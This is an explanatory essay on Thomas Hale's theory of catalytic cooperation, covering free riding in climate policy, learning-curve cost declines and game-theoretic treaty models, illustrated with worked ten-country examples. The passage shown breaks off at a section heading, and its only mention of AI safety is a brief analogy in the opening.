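# Catalytic cooperation: how falling clean-technology costs changed the climate prisoner's dilemma, and whether AI safety could follow

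## The climate prisoner's dilemma and the learning curve

Catalytic cooperation is cooperation that grows over time because early action raises the benefits or lowers the costs of later action. Thomas Hale, in *Catalytic cooperation* (2018), offered it as an alternative to the standard account of climate politics. In the standard account, every country would gain if all cut their emissions, but each prefers to leave the cost to others, and only a treaty with monitoring and sanctions can get them to cooperate. Solar panels illustrate Hale's alternative. A few governments paid for them when they were expensive, the price fell, and countries that care little about the climate now install them because they are cheap. How much the early spending lowered the price is disputed. Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone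 while everyone benefits from the lower risk.

Two older ideas lie behind the argument. Game theorists supplied the prisoner's dilemma, and an aircraft engineer supplied the learning curve.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is one that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that does not run down as more people enjoy it. A stable climate is a global public good. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* notes that each country's contribution benefits all countries, whether or not they contributed. So a government that cuts emissions pays the full cost but gets only its own country's share of the benefit. This tempts governments to free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

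An example with invented numbers makes the temptation exact. Take ten identical countries, each of which can either act on emissions or stay out. Acting costs a country 8 and gives every one of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. What a country ends up with depends on how many of the other nine act:

| Other countries acting | Result if this country acts | Result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
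| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 |

In every row, staying out is better by 7, because the country saves the 8 and gives up only the 1 that its own action would have brought it. Staying out is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. So all ten countries stay out and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if all had acted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which not cooperating is each player's dominant strategy, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. If eight countries act, they only break even, while the two outsiders gain 8 each.

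Real governments choose how much to do as well as whether to act. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) models this choice. Each country contributes an amount *x*, values each unit of all countries' total contributions *X* at *a*, and bears a cost that rises faster the more it contributes. Its payoff is *aX* − (*k* + *x*)²/2. The term *k* sets the cost of the first unit, and a negative *k* represents a local benefit from acting, such as cleaner air. A country acting in its own interest contributes *a* − *k*, but the *n* countries together would do best if each contributed *na* − *k*. With ten countries and *k* = 0, each would need to contribute ten times what it would choose on its own.

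If m of the countries form a club and agree to do what is best for the group, each member contributes ma − k. A member that leaves saves (m² − 1)a²/2 in costs but loses 2(m − 1)a² in benefits, half because it contributes less and half because the remaining members do too. The loss is at least as large as the saving only when m is three or less, so a club of four or more is unstable. Harstad points out that actual treaties have far more members than this and that other assumptions about costs and benefits give other numbers, so the figure of three is best read as a sign of how strong the incentive to leave is.

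In theory, repeating the game can sustain cooperation. Suppose the ten countries play every year, and a single defection ends cooperation for good. A defector gets 9 once and then nothing, while a cooperator gets 2 every year. Cooperating is better for a country as long as its government values next year's gains at least seven-ninths (about 78%) as much as this year's. Kerr, Lippert and Lou mention the general version of this result, which holds for sufficiently patient players, and add that thirty years of climate negotiations have not confirmed it. One weakness is that punishing a defector also hurts the other nine countries, because they must stop acting even though each would still gain 1 a year by continuing without it.

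*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the main case in which climate change would not be a prisoner's dilemma. If governments knew that warming beyond a certain level would bring catastrophe, and that staying below it required a large emitter's cuts, that emitter would want to cut once it trusted enough others to do the same. In this coordination game, countries would still need to trust each other but would no longer be tempted to cheat. However, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed that uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and governments do face that uncertainty.

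### From Kyoto to Paris

The lesson of the dilemma for diplomats was that promises need enforcement. Barrett (1999) argued in *International Cooperation* that, in a single round of the game, states without a common authority cannot reach the better outcome unless some mechanism holds them to it. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a voluntary 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions had risen 32% by 2004, Barrett (2008) reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each adopted the Toronto target, and all four missed it. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997, made targets legally binding instead. According to the UNFCCC's summary, *The Kyoto Protocol*, the targets covered 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, came with a compliance system, and averaged 5% below 1990 levels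 over the years 2008 to 2012. Negotiators expected later agreements to tighten the caps and eventually extend them to developing countries, which had none. Barrett judged that the treaty lacked the enforcement its own design required. The United States stayed out, while Canada joined but had emissions 30% above its target by 2005.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the attempt to impose targets from above with pledges that each government writes for itself, called "nationally determined contributions". Governments report on their progress and submit a new pledge every five years, which is meant to be more ambitious, after a joint review of what all the pledges add up to. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* lists 194 parties as of January 2026, and C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025) reports that the first full cycle was completed in 2025. The treaty is binding, but nobody can penalise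 a country for missing the target it set. A country can also leave, and President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in both 2017 and 2025, according to MIT's climate guide.

Taken at face value, the prisoner's dilemma implies that this arrangement will achieve little. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who spent two decades at the Environmental Defense Fund, thinks the dilemma gets too much of the blame. In *Whatever Works*, he argues that free riding becomes the main obstacle only once the key states have decided at home that the problem is worth solving, and for most of the history of climate talks they had not. China's 2014 commitment to a peak in its emissions, for instance, owed more to air pollution from coal than to the climate. If he is right, weak treaties are poor evidence of free riding, since countries that do not much want a good will under-supply it even when nobody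 is cheating. Whether or not he is right, lowering the cost of cutting emissions reduces both the reward for free riding and the sacrifice that a government has to persuade its voters to accept.

### The learning curve

The cost of making many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production means everything made so far, not the output of one year. Economists write the relation as

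C(x) = C0 (x/x0)^(−b)

Here x0 is cumulative production at the starting date, C0 is the unit cost at that date, and C(x) is the unit cost once cumulative production reaches x. The exponent b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) and most of the literature call this fraction the learning rate.

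At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = log(1/0.8)/log 2, or about 0.32. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, of its starting value, a fall of about 89%. Small differences in the learning rate compound, so ten doublings cut the cost by 65% at a 10% rate and by 97% at a 30% rate.

Ten doublings multiply total production by 1,024, and each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before. An industry that has made 1,000 units needs to make another 1,000 for its first doubling and another 512,000 for its tenth. If the first unit in this stretch cost $100, the first doubling lowers the price by $20 and the tenth by less than $3. Early buyers therefore pay the highest prices, but each unit they buy also reduces the cost by far more than a later unit does. This is much of the case for subsidising a young technology.

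The rule goes back to Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who in 1936 published a study of how the cost of an airplane changes as a factory builds more of them. When he plotted each airplane's cost against its place in the production sequence, with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. His data were limited. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of his series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. Wright's exponent for airplanes was about one-third, which corresponds to the 20% rate in the example above, while the cost of raw materials fell only about 5% per doubling, as *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) recounts. Later researchers fitted the same curve to ships, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors, and many now call it Wright's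 law. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe Wright's conjecture as one about a given model of airplane in a given plant. Climate economists extend it to the whole world's output of solar panels, which assumes that lessons learned in one factory reach the others.

### Learning, scale and research

At least three processes can make a technology's costs fall, and a chart of the decline does not show which were at work. In learning by doing, workers get quicker and engineers remove faults because they have done the job before. Economies of scale come from a high rate of output, because a plant that makes hundreds of units a month can spread its set-up costs and justify specialised machines. Laboratory research can lower costs even if the factories are producing nothing.

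Wright did not separate learning from economies of scale. The causes he listed for falling costs included workers becoming more skilled, but also set-up time being spread over more units and less skilled labour being used as tooling improved. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright's paper and finds that only one is clearly learning by the organisation, while the other two fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. Statistics can only partly separate the two effects, because cumulative output and monthly output rise together in a growing industry.

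In Mishina's own case, the B-17 bomber, labour per aircraft eventually rose even though cumulative output was still growing. Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle delivered five of the production version in September 1941, and each took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour. By March 1944 the plant was delivering 362 a month, and that August labour per airframe reached its low of 15,316 hours. A simple learning curve fitted to the whole run gives a fall of 27.9% per doubling of cumulative output, although Mishina warns that this estimate is biased. Then Boeing began to wind the programme down. In December 1944 the plant delivered 100 aircraft, and each took 21,357 hours, two-fifths more than in August. A pure learning curve would have had the hours still falling. Some of the earlier gain must have come from the pace of production, though the plant was also converting to a newer bomber, the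 B-29, which may have disrupted the work.

Research causes a similar confusion. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that fitting cost to cumulative production alone attributes all savings from research to learning by doing, and so overstates how much production lowered costs. The paper adds that the learning curve applies only to technologies already on the market, and that costs may even rise before a technology gets there.

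Costs may also simply fall with time. Forecasters call this Moore's law, after the steady progress of computer chips, and it is hard to distinguish from Wright's law. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling equals a fall of about 7% a year, so both rules fit the data equally well. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) says this has been true of every data set studied so far, and that the two forecasts will diverge only when growth slows. It cites a study of production in the Second World War, when military demand pushed output up. That study indicated that extra demand does lower prices, but it also found that the two rules predicted costs about equally well.

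Whether costs fall with time or with production hardly matters to a forecaster while production keeps growing, but it matters a great deal for catalytic cooperation. If costs fall with time, a country can wait for cheap technology and lose nothing, and the countries that bought early merely overpaid. If costs fall with production, somebody has to buy the expensive units, and the technology never becomes cheap if everyone waits. Economies of scale and research complicate this but don't overturn it, since early demand can pay for big factories and give firms a reason to do research.

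In the ten-country example, acting costs 8 no matter how many countries have already acted. With a learning curve, the cost falls as more countries act. Once it drops below 1, a country gains from acting even if no other country does. At a 20% learning rate, ten doublings would bring the cost from 8 to about 0.86. But nearly all of those doublings have to happen while acting still costs a country more than it gets back, so ten identical countries would each wait for another to begin.

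## Hale's argument: how early action changes later countries' interests

Hale's argument depends on differences between countries. Some have heavily polluted air, some import most of their fuel, and some have voters who want action. Such countries may act at a price that deters others. Hale's 2018 working paper relies on a critical mass of these first movers. The 2020 journal version lists three features of mitigation (cutting emissions) that allow them to draw others in: joint goods, preference heterogeneity and increasing returns. Where all three are present, Hale argues, the main barrier to cooperation is that nobody has a reason to start, and free riding matters less. He claims this only for "important elements" of mitigation.

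### Joint goods, differing preferences and increasing returns

Joint goods are private benefits that come with a contribution to a shared good. A city that swaps coal power for wind slightly slows global warming and gives its own residents cleaner air. Hale gives less air pollution and energy security as examples in a December 2020 summary of his theory on the political science site Good Authority. The standard model omits these benefits or treats them as small. Green (2015) points out in *Nationally Self Interested Climate Change Mitigation* that calling climate change a prisoner's dilemma assumes that a representative state loses by acting, whether or not other states act.

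In the original ten-country example, a country lost 7 by acting. If it also got a private benefit of more than 7, it would gain by acting alone, and staying out would no longer be its dominant strategy. Harstad's model already allows for this by using a negative *k* to represent local benefits. But joint goods alone have a limited effect, because a country takes only the action that leaves it better off, and this doesn't change what other countries would gain or lose by acting.

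Preference heterogeneity means that actors differ in how much they value acting. A model built around a representative state averages out these differences, so it misses the countries that would act first. Some governments face a concerned public or strong pro-climate lobbies, according to Global Tipping Points' *International climate governance and the diffusion of political change* (2023), a later summary of Hale's conditions. Others are unusually exposed to climate damage. Hale also counts cities, provinces and companies as actors, so a reluctant country can contain actors that are eager to act, such as California in the United States.

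For costs to fall, however, some of the eager actors have to be large. Small island states have more reason than almost anyone to want emissions cut, but they buy too few solar panels to lower the world price.

Increasing returns means that each round of action makes the next one cheaper or more rewarding. The learning curve describes how costs fall, but the benefits can also grow. For example, an electric car is more useful in a country where earlier buyers have already attracted charging stations. Hale's main example is renewable energy, where California and Germany were among the early investors.

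Economists usually assume the opposite, that each further cut costs more than the last because a country makes the easy cuts first. Both can be true, because the last tonne of emissions costs more to avoid than the first in any one year, while the cost of avoiding all of them falls over a decade. Hale's argument depends on that fall being large. The basic treaty models leave it out, though some newer ones include it.

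### Ten countries and a falling price

The ten-country example shows what happens when all three conditions hold. Acting now means buying a clean technology that costs 8 at first and gets 20% cheaper each time the number of adopters doubles. Each adopter still gives all ten countries a benefit of 1, but now also gets a private benefit. This is 7.5 for country A, and 7.2, 5.6, 4.8, 4.3, 3.9, 3.6, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.0 for countries B to J. A country joins when its private benefit, plus the 1 it gets from its own adoption, reaches the current price.

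| Country | Private benefit plus 1 | Countries already in | Current price | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 0 | 8.00 | Yes |
| B | 8.2 | 1 | 8.00 | Yes |
| C | 6.6 | 2 | 6.40 | Yes |
| D | 5.8 | 3 | 5.62 | Yes |
| E | 5.3 | 4 | 5.12 | Yes |
| F | 4.9 | 5 | 4.77 | Yes |
| G | 4.6 | 6 | 4.49 | Yes |
| H | 4.4 | 7 | 4.28 | Yes |
| I | 4.2 | 8 | 4.10 | Yes |
| J | 3.0 | 9 | 3.94 | No |

(B pays as much as A because the first doubling, from one adopter to two, comes only when B joins.)

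Nine countries join without a treaty, promise or threat. Country I would have lost 3.8 by acting at the opening price, but it gains 0.1 by acting after the other eight have joined.

The result depends on all three conditions. Without private benefits, no country would start, and the ten would be back in the original dilemma. If all ten had the average private benefit of 4.55, no country would start either, because each would gain only 5.55 from acting, well below the price of 8. If the price stayed at 8, A and B would join and the rest would not. At the start, this last case looks exactly like the catalytic one, so action by a few rich countries doesn't show that others will follow.

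Country J still free-rides, getting 9 from the other countries' action without acting itself. If it joined, it would end up with about 8.06, a loss of 0.94, while the other nine would gain 1 each. The others could make up J's loss by paying it about 0.1 each, but that would require the kind of agreement that catalytic cooperation was supposed to make unnecessary.

If B's private benefit is 6.5 instead of 7.2 and everything else is unchanged, B's total benefit is 7.5. That is less than the price of 8, so B stays out. The price then stays at 8, which is too high for C, and the process stops at one country. The seven countries from C to I are as willing to act as before, but the price never falls to a level they would accept. If somebody gave B the missing 0.5, all seven would follow in turn, and the ten countries together would gain about 82 instead of 9.5.

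Hale has this situation in mind when he says that the difficulty lies in starting. But it is less distinct from free riding than he suggests. B faces the same kind of trade-off as any country in a prisoner's dilemma, because by joining it would lose 0.5 while the other nine would gain 9 in total. The real difference is that in the original dilemma every country needs an incentive worth 7 to join, however many others have already joined, while here only one country needs an incentive, worth 0.5, and needs it only once.

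The joining rule also assumes that governments consider only today's price. If they look ahead, confidence that others will follow can replace a subsidy. A government in B that foresaw the seven followers would join without one, because it would end up with 7.5 instead of 1.

Foresight can also cause delay, because a country that expects others to bring the price down has a reason to wait. Nobody in the example gets a lower price by waiting, because I chose numbers that leave no one else ready to bring it down. In reality, several countries may be ready at once, each hoping that another will pay for the next fall in price. Patt, Rajamani and colleagues (2022), who wrote the chapter on international cooperation in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), note that green innovation is partly a public good, so countries do too little of it for the same reasons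 that they cut emissions too little. Countries can therefore free ride on each other's spending to develop the technology, just as they can on each other's emissions cuts.

### The Paris Agreement as a catalytic institution

A catalytic institution changes actors' preferences and strategies over time rather than enforcing commitments. In the example, it would provide the 0.5 that B is missing or convince B that others will follow.

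Hale thinks the Paris Agreement is built around this logic. Governments write their own pledges, so willing countries don't have to wait for reluctant ones. In the Good Authority article, he adds that the treaty's reviews help governments learn and build their capacity to act. He also says the treaty encourages cities and businesses to join in, which adds more potential leaders.

The five-year cycle of pledges fits the theory especially well. A target that country D accepted at a price of 8 would be far too weak at a price of 5.62, and negotiators who fix targets in advance have to guess how far the price will fall. Under Paris, D writes a new pledge when it knows the new price, although it is not obliged to set a stronger target.

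Hale also points to the treaty's survival. Donald Trump won the 2016 election during that year's UN climate conference in Marrakesh, and many delegates feared that the agreement would collapse if he took the United States out. Within days the conference unanimously reaffirmed the treaty's goals. When Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, other countries stayed in, and many American states, cities and companies said they would carry on. If fear of retaliation had been keeping countries in the agreement, the departure of such a large member should have done more damage. In the catalytic account, a country that leaves does not undo the price falls that its spending has already helped bring about. I think this episode is weak evidence, though, because a government gives up very little by staying in a treaty that cannot penalise anyone.

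The stronger test is whether pledges rise. In 2020 Hale called the next round, due at the Glasgow conference, the first big test, and the standard was a course for less than 2°C of warming. In *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, Rowan (2025) was able to quantify both the Paris and the Glasgow pledges of 112 countries. Of these, 73 strengthened their targets, nine left them unchanged and 30 weakened them. Rowan cites an estimate that the Glasgow pledges would meet Hale's standard if governments carried them out in full, limiting warming to about 1.9°C by 2100, compared with 2.1 to 3.2°C for the Paris pledges.

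Sachs (2019) observed that many governments were not meeting even their modest first pledges and that the agreement had not restrained the growth of global emissions. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) see a deliberate trade-off in the agreement's design, in which flexibility makes it robust but often less effective.

Patt, Rajamani and colleagues find that experts disagree about whether the Paris Agreement will reach its goals, partly because they make different assumptions about what stops countries from acting. Experts who think the obstacle is free riding focus on the treaty's lack of enforcement, while those who think it is cost or limited capacity focus on how the treaty helps with both. Evidence about pledges will not settle the disagreement, because pledges could rise because the treaty works or because solar panels got cheaper for other reasons.

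The timing also fits Hale's reading poorly. Germany and California did much of their early spending on renewables before the 2015 Paris Agreement, so the agreement contributed little to his best example of increasing returns. The example supports the idea of catalytic cooperation but doesn't show that catalytic institutions produce it. The IPCC chapter concludes, with medium confidence, that the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, increased investment in low-carbon technologies. If so, some of the catalytic effect came from a treaty designed to prevent free riding.

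*Climate Ambition and Sustainable Development for a New Decade* (Chan, Boran and colleagues, 2021), which Hale co-authored, reviewed the efforts around the UN climate talks to mobilise cities, companies and other non-state actors, including 70 large cooperative initiatives launched before the Paris conference. One criterion was whether these efforts were "catalytic", meaning that they generated additional action, particularly in the places and on the subjects that most needed it. The review found that the number of recorded actions had grown, but that relatively few came from developing countries and that mobilisation still depended heavily on big events. Recorded actions are an imperfect measure, since a city can act without registering it, but the pattern is disappointing for a process that is supposed to spread outwards from its leaders.

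### Where the conditions fail

Hale's phrase "important elements" allows for many exceptions, such as capturing and burying the carbon dioxide from a cement works. The equipment may get cheaper with practice, but the owner still pays more to make the same cement, and the neighbours gain little. Because capture brings almost no private benefit, its price has to fall nearly to zero before the owner wants to act.

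Steel mills also compete with each other. A mill that pays more for a clean process loses customers to mills that don't, so its owner cares very much whether the others act, as in the standard model. Hale acknowledges that the Paris Agreement lacks concrete drivers of change and reports calls for separate cooperation in sectors such as steel and shipping, along with changes to trade and investment law. But according to Patt, Rajamani and colleagues, the sectoral agreements for aviation and shipping have goals far weaker than the Paris temperature target would require.

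A larger problem is that a country can adopt clean technology without giving up fossil fuels. It can install cheap solar panels and go on burning as much coal as before, particularly if its demand for electricity is growing. The learning curve makes the panels attractive, but it doesn't close the coal plants, whose emissions warm the climate.

The owners of coal plants, mines and oil fields also fight back. *Global Climate Policy Beyond the Paris Agreement* describes a line of research, to which Hale has contributed, that treats climate policy as "existential politics", in which owners defend the value of their assets against both a changing climate and new regulation. Cheaper clean technology may intensify this fight because it threatens the assets sooner.

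In the example, a country whose economy depends on exporting oil might have a private benefit of −3 from acting. The better climate would add 1, for a total of −2, so the country would not act even if the technology were free. Hale concedes that the Paris Agreement cannot coerce such laggards.

### Norms, lobbies and policy experience

Early action by some countries can lead others to act even if it doesn't lower the price of clean technology. Hale writes of shifting "preferences and strategies", which covers much more than prices. Learning lowers the prices in the ten-country table, but early action can also raise the benefit a government expects from acting, or lower costs unrelated to the hardware.

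Norms are one such channel. A few states adopt a standard of conduct and press others to do the same, and if enough join, the rest come to see it as normal. Global Tipping Points gives the example of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that began a campaign for climate justice in 2019. By 2023 the UN General Assembly had adopted its resolution by consensus, with 132 countries as co-sponsors. The resolution asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on what governments owe people threatened by climate change. Vanuatu did this with almost no purchasing power. However, voting for a resolution requires little of a government, and it is harder to say how many tonnes of emissions such a norm prevents.

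Domestic lobbies mostly keep early movers from turning back. A government that subsidises solar power creates installers, manufacturers and workers who will defend the subsidy at the next election. This effect reaches other countries only if they build industries of their own, which cheap imported panels may discourage.

Policy experience spreads between countries more easily. Once one ministry has learned how to run an auction for wind power or connect thousands of rooftop panels to a grid, others can copy its rules and avoid its mistakes. This lowers the cost of acting, but the saving would not be reflected in the price of a panel. Governments can also share this experience deliberately, and the Paris reviews are meant to help them do so.

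One way to tell these channels apart is to look at which countries follow which. A fall in the world price reaches both friends and rivals, unless tariffs interfere, while norms and peer pressure should spread between countries with close ties. Rowan found that governments strengthened their Glasgow pledges more when their closest political partners, measured by shared membership of international organisations, had made strong pledges in Paris. He criticises Hale's theory for neglecting relationships between states. Van Coppenolle (2025) also found that second-round pledges converged among countries with similar politics or in the same region, but diverged among countries with similar incomes.

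A single world price can't easily explain those patterns, so factors other than cost seem to matter. But allies and neighbours tend to share climates, fuels and trading partners, which could also explain the patterns. And both studies are about pledges, which peer pressure probably affects more than it affects a utility's decision about what to build.

The channels call for different policies. If an early mover influences other countries mainly through falling costs, it should buy in bulk, and whether they admire it hardly matters. If it influences them mainly through norms, a small country with a good diplomat may achieve more than a large one with a big subsidy. Cost reductions are probably also harder to reverse, because a new government can quickly repudiate a norm, but engineers abroad will still know how to build cheaper panels.

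### What would count against the theory

A country acting on its own is not enough to confirm Hale's account. Patt, Rajamani and colleagues point out that the public-good model also allows individual countries to act ambitiously. The model implies only that they would do more under a cooperative agreement. In the ten-country example, A and B join even if the price never changes, provided their private benefits are the right size.

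If costs stay fixed, as in the standard model, early action gives later countries no new reason to act. In some versions of the model they do less, because others have already done part of the job. If cooperation is catalytic, countries that once refused should join after costs fall, roughly in order of how much they gain privately, without needing a promise from anyone else. They should also continue if an early mover drops out, as long as costs stay down.

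Small differences at the start should also matter a great deal, as they did for B. This prediction is hard to test because we can't observe how the 2000s would have gone without Germany's subsidies.

Several findings would count against the theory. One is that countries with plenty to gain from cheap clean technology still adopt it only when a treaty obliges them or a donor pays. Another is that costs would have fallen just as quickly without the early buyers, which would mean that their purchases did not speed up the decline. A third is that later countries buy the cheap technology without using less fossil fuel. In that case, Hale would be right about adoption, but the cooperation would have done little for the climate.

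The theory also risks fitting any order of adoption, if researchers work out each country's private benefit only afterwards. They could say that a country joined late because its benefit was small, and that another never joined because its benefit was even smaller. A fair test has to estimate the benefits first, for instance from air pollution and fuel import bills, and then compare them with which countries joined and when.

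## Formal models and laboratory games: when cheaper technology helps cooperation

Hale's informal argument leaves open how far the price has to fall, who pays to lower it, and what everyone else does in the meantime. Economists have to specify these points to build a formal model, and their conclusions depend on what they assume. In some models, the first adopters lead everyone else to adopt. In others, governments that expect the technology to become cheap invest less in it and pollute more while they wait.

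The effect of cheaper technology on cooperation depends largely on whether countries' efforts are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Efforts are complements if a country does more when others do more, and substitutes if it does less. Hale's early movers can spur others to act only if efforts are complements.

### How a few adopters can tip the rest

In 2006 Barrett asked whether a climate treaty would work better if governments used it to develop and adopt "breakthrough" technologies instead of capping emissions. In his model, countries pay for research, decide whether to join a coalition, and then choose whether to adopt the new technology at a fixed cost. Hoel and de Zeeuw recount in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (2009) that Barrett's answer was mostly no, because countries still gain by free riding.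 He made an exception for technologies with increasing returns.

*Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) builds a game around that exception. Identical countries can each switch from an old, polluting technology to a new, clean one. The cost of switching falls by a fixed amount for every other country that switches.

The table uses the ten identical countries of the original dilemma, but the cost of 8 now applies only to a country that switches alone. For each other country that switches, the cost falls by 0.5 with the first technology and by 1.2 with the second. A country's net gain is its own benefit of 1 minus the cost. A negative cost means the new technology is cheaper than the old one.

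| Other countries switching | Slow fall: cost | Slow fall: net gain | Fast fall: cost | Fast fall: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | −7.0 | 8.0 | −7.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | −4.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.8 | 3.8 |

When the cost falls slowly, a country does better in every row by keeping the old technology. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, even though the cost has more than halved by the last row. When the cost falls fast, a country does better by switching once six others have, which is the tipping point. The game is then a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which either nobody switches or everybody does.

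Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther have applied the same idea to climate negotiations. They look for a "tipping set", a group of countries whose adoption makes adoption the best choice for all the others. With the fast fall in costs, any six of the ten countries form a tipping set.

The six still have to switch, however, and a country that switches alone loses 7. When countries' private benefits differ, they can switch one at a time, as in Hale's account. Identical countries have to switch together, which Barrett stresses is risky. His remedy is a treaty with a participation threshold. Countries first decide whether to join, and the members then switch only if there are enough of them to reach the tipping point. In the example, six members would be enough, because each of the four outsiders would then gain by switching too. The treaty works without punishment, and no country risks being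 the only one to switch.

Research can change the game as well, but only if it lowers the cost far enough. With the slow fall, a programme that cut the opening cost from 8 to 6 would achieve nothing, because the tenth country would still pay 1.5 for a benefit of 1. Cutting it to 5 would lower the tenth country's cost to 0.5 and turn the dilemma into a coordination game. If all ten then switched, each would end up with 9.5. A programme costing 40 would be well worth it if the ten countries split the cost at 4 each, but no country would pay the 40 alone.

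Barrett suggests international standards for whole sectors, such as aviation, shipping, aluminium and steel. This partly answers the objection about competition between steel mills, since a standard would bind them all. But governments would have to enforce the standard until enough mills had switched.

A game with a good stable outcome can still end in a bad one. Narita and Wagner, in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, studied technologies that become more valuable as more countries use them. This property can make full cooperation self-sustaining, but it also makes each country less certain what the others will do. For some technologies in their model, adoption depends entirely on what countries expect each other to do.

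### Who pays for the research

Hoel and de Zeeuw changed one assumption in Barrett's 2006 model, letting the cost of adoption fall as countries spend more on research. Their example has 20 identical countries. Each adoption gives every country a benefit of 1, and adopting costs 225/*M*, where *M* is what all countries together have spent on research. A country will adopt on its own only if the cost is 1 or less, so total research spending must reach at least 225.

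If all 20 countries acted as one, they would spend only 67. Adoption would then cost each country about 3.4, more than its own benefit of 1, but all would adopt anyway because each adoption also benefits the others. Each country would have a net benefit of 13.29.

Without cooperation there are two stable outcomes. In one, nobody does any research and nobody adopts. In the other, each country spends 11.25 on research, the cost falls to exactly 1, all 20 adopt, and each ends up with 7.75. No country wants to spend less than its share, because the cost would then stay above 1 and nobody would adopt. The second outcome comes close to what Hale describes, in that every country adopts out of self-interest. But the countries spend more than three times as much on research as they would under full cooperation, because the cost has to fall far enough that each country would adopt even without having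 promised to.

A coalition can do better, and the largest stable one has 16 members. They spend 60 on research, adopt at a cost of 3.75 and end up with 8.5 each. If one left, the other 15 would get only about 7.25 each by carrying on, so they would dissolve the coalition and return to the outcome worth 7.75. The member that left would also get 7.75, which is less than the 8.5 it gets by staying. The threat of dissolution therefore supports a far larger coalition than the three-member coalition in Harstad's basic model.

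The four outsiders do best, each getting 16 at no cost. None of them adopts the technology, because adopting still costs 3.75 and brings the adopter a benefit of only 1. So cooperation has made the technology cheaper without spreading it beyond the members.

The result is also fragile because it depends on the countries having the 7.75 outcome to fall back on. With 20 countries, that outcome exists only if research spending of 380 or less brings the cost of adoption down to 1. If the technology is harder to develop, so that adopting it costs 400/*M*, the stable coalition has 12 members, each of which gains less than 0.5, while each outsider gains 12. Hoel and de Zeeuw also assume that countries are identical and that only research lowers the cost. They leave learning by doing, the process most important to Hale, for later work.

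### Why countries may invest too little

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reviews games in which countries can react to one another over time. In each period, every country decides how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, and green technology, such as windmills, also accumulates.

In these games windmills are a public good even if nobody abroad learns anything from them. Other governments expect a country with many windmills to burn less fuel, leaving the climate in better shape, so they can burn more themselves and build fewer windmills. A government that foresees this builds less, hoping that others will do more. Countries' efforts are therefore substitutes, and the result is worse than in a model where countries choose only once.

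The prospect of a treaty can reduce investment further. Suppose two countries each use 100 units of energy, all from fossil fuels, and negotiators will limit their combined emissions to 140 units. If neither country has invested in clean energy, each gets an allowance of 70 and uses 70 units of energy. If one has already built windmills that supply 20 units, negotiators who want equal sacrifices will let each country use 80 units, so the country with windmills gets an allowance of 60 and the other gets 80. The early mover paid for 20 units but can use only 10 more than if it hadn't invested, and with ten countries it would gain only 2.

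Economists call this a hold-up problem, because the countries that have invested least can hold up the talks until they get better terms. Harstad shows that, because of this problem, a series of short agreements can leave countries worse off than no agreement. A long agreement works better because a country that invests after the caps are fixed keeps more of the gain. But governments can't know several decades ahead what the caps should be, so an agreement can also be too long.

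This is a problem for Hale, who favors frequent revision of pledges under the Paris Agreement. If a government expects cheaper technology to bring demands for a tougher pledge, it has less reason to make the technology cheaper. The problem should be milder under Paris than in the negotiations Harstad models, though, because each government writes its own pledge and can resist those demands.

Some of Harstad's other results favour early investment. A country with plenty of renewable energy gains less from breaking its promise to limit emissions, so a treaty may require members to invest more than would otherwise be efficient to make their promises credible. The hold-up problem can also enlarge a coalition. If some countries stay out, the members may choose a short agreement, hoping that more will join the next one. Short agreements discourage investment, which hurts the outsiders too, so staying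 out becomes less attractive.

Jaakkola and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, added uncertainty about when the cheap technology will arrive. Each country chooses a carbon price and a research budget, and the chance of a breakthrough rises with the research that all countries have accumulated. Every country gets the breakthrough at once, so each free-rides by setting its carbon price too low and spending too little on research. Each also pollutes more and invests less than it otherwise would to push the others into doing more. In the paper's simulations, this strategic effect can be very strong.

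The result depends largely on the assumption that everyone gets the breakthrough at once. The paper notes that in patent races, where the winner gets a monopoly, firms may spend too much on research as each tries to be first. A government that expects its own manufacturers to dominate a new industry has a similar reason to hurry.

### The incentive to wait

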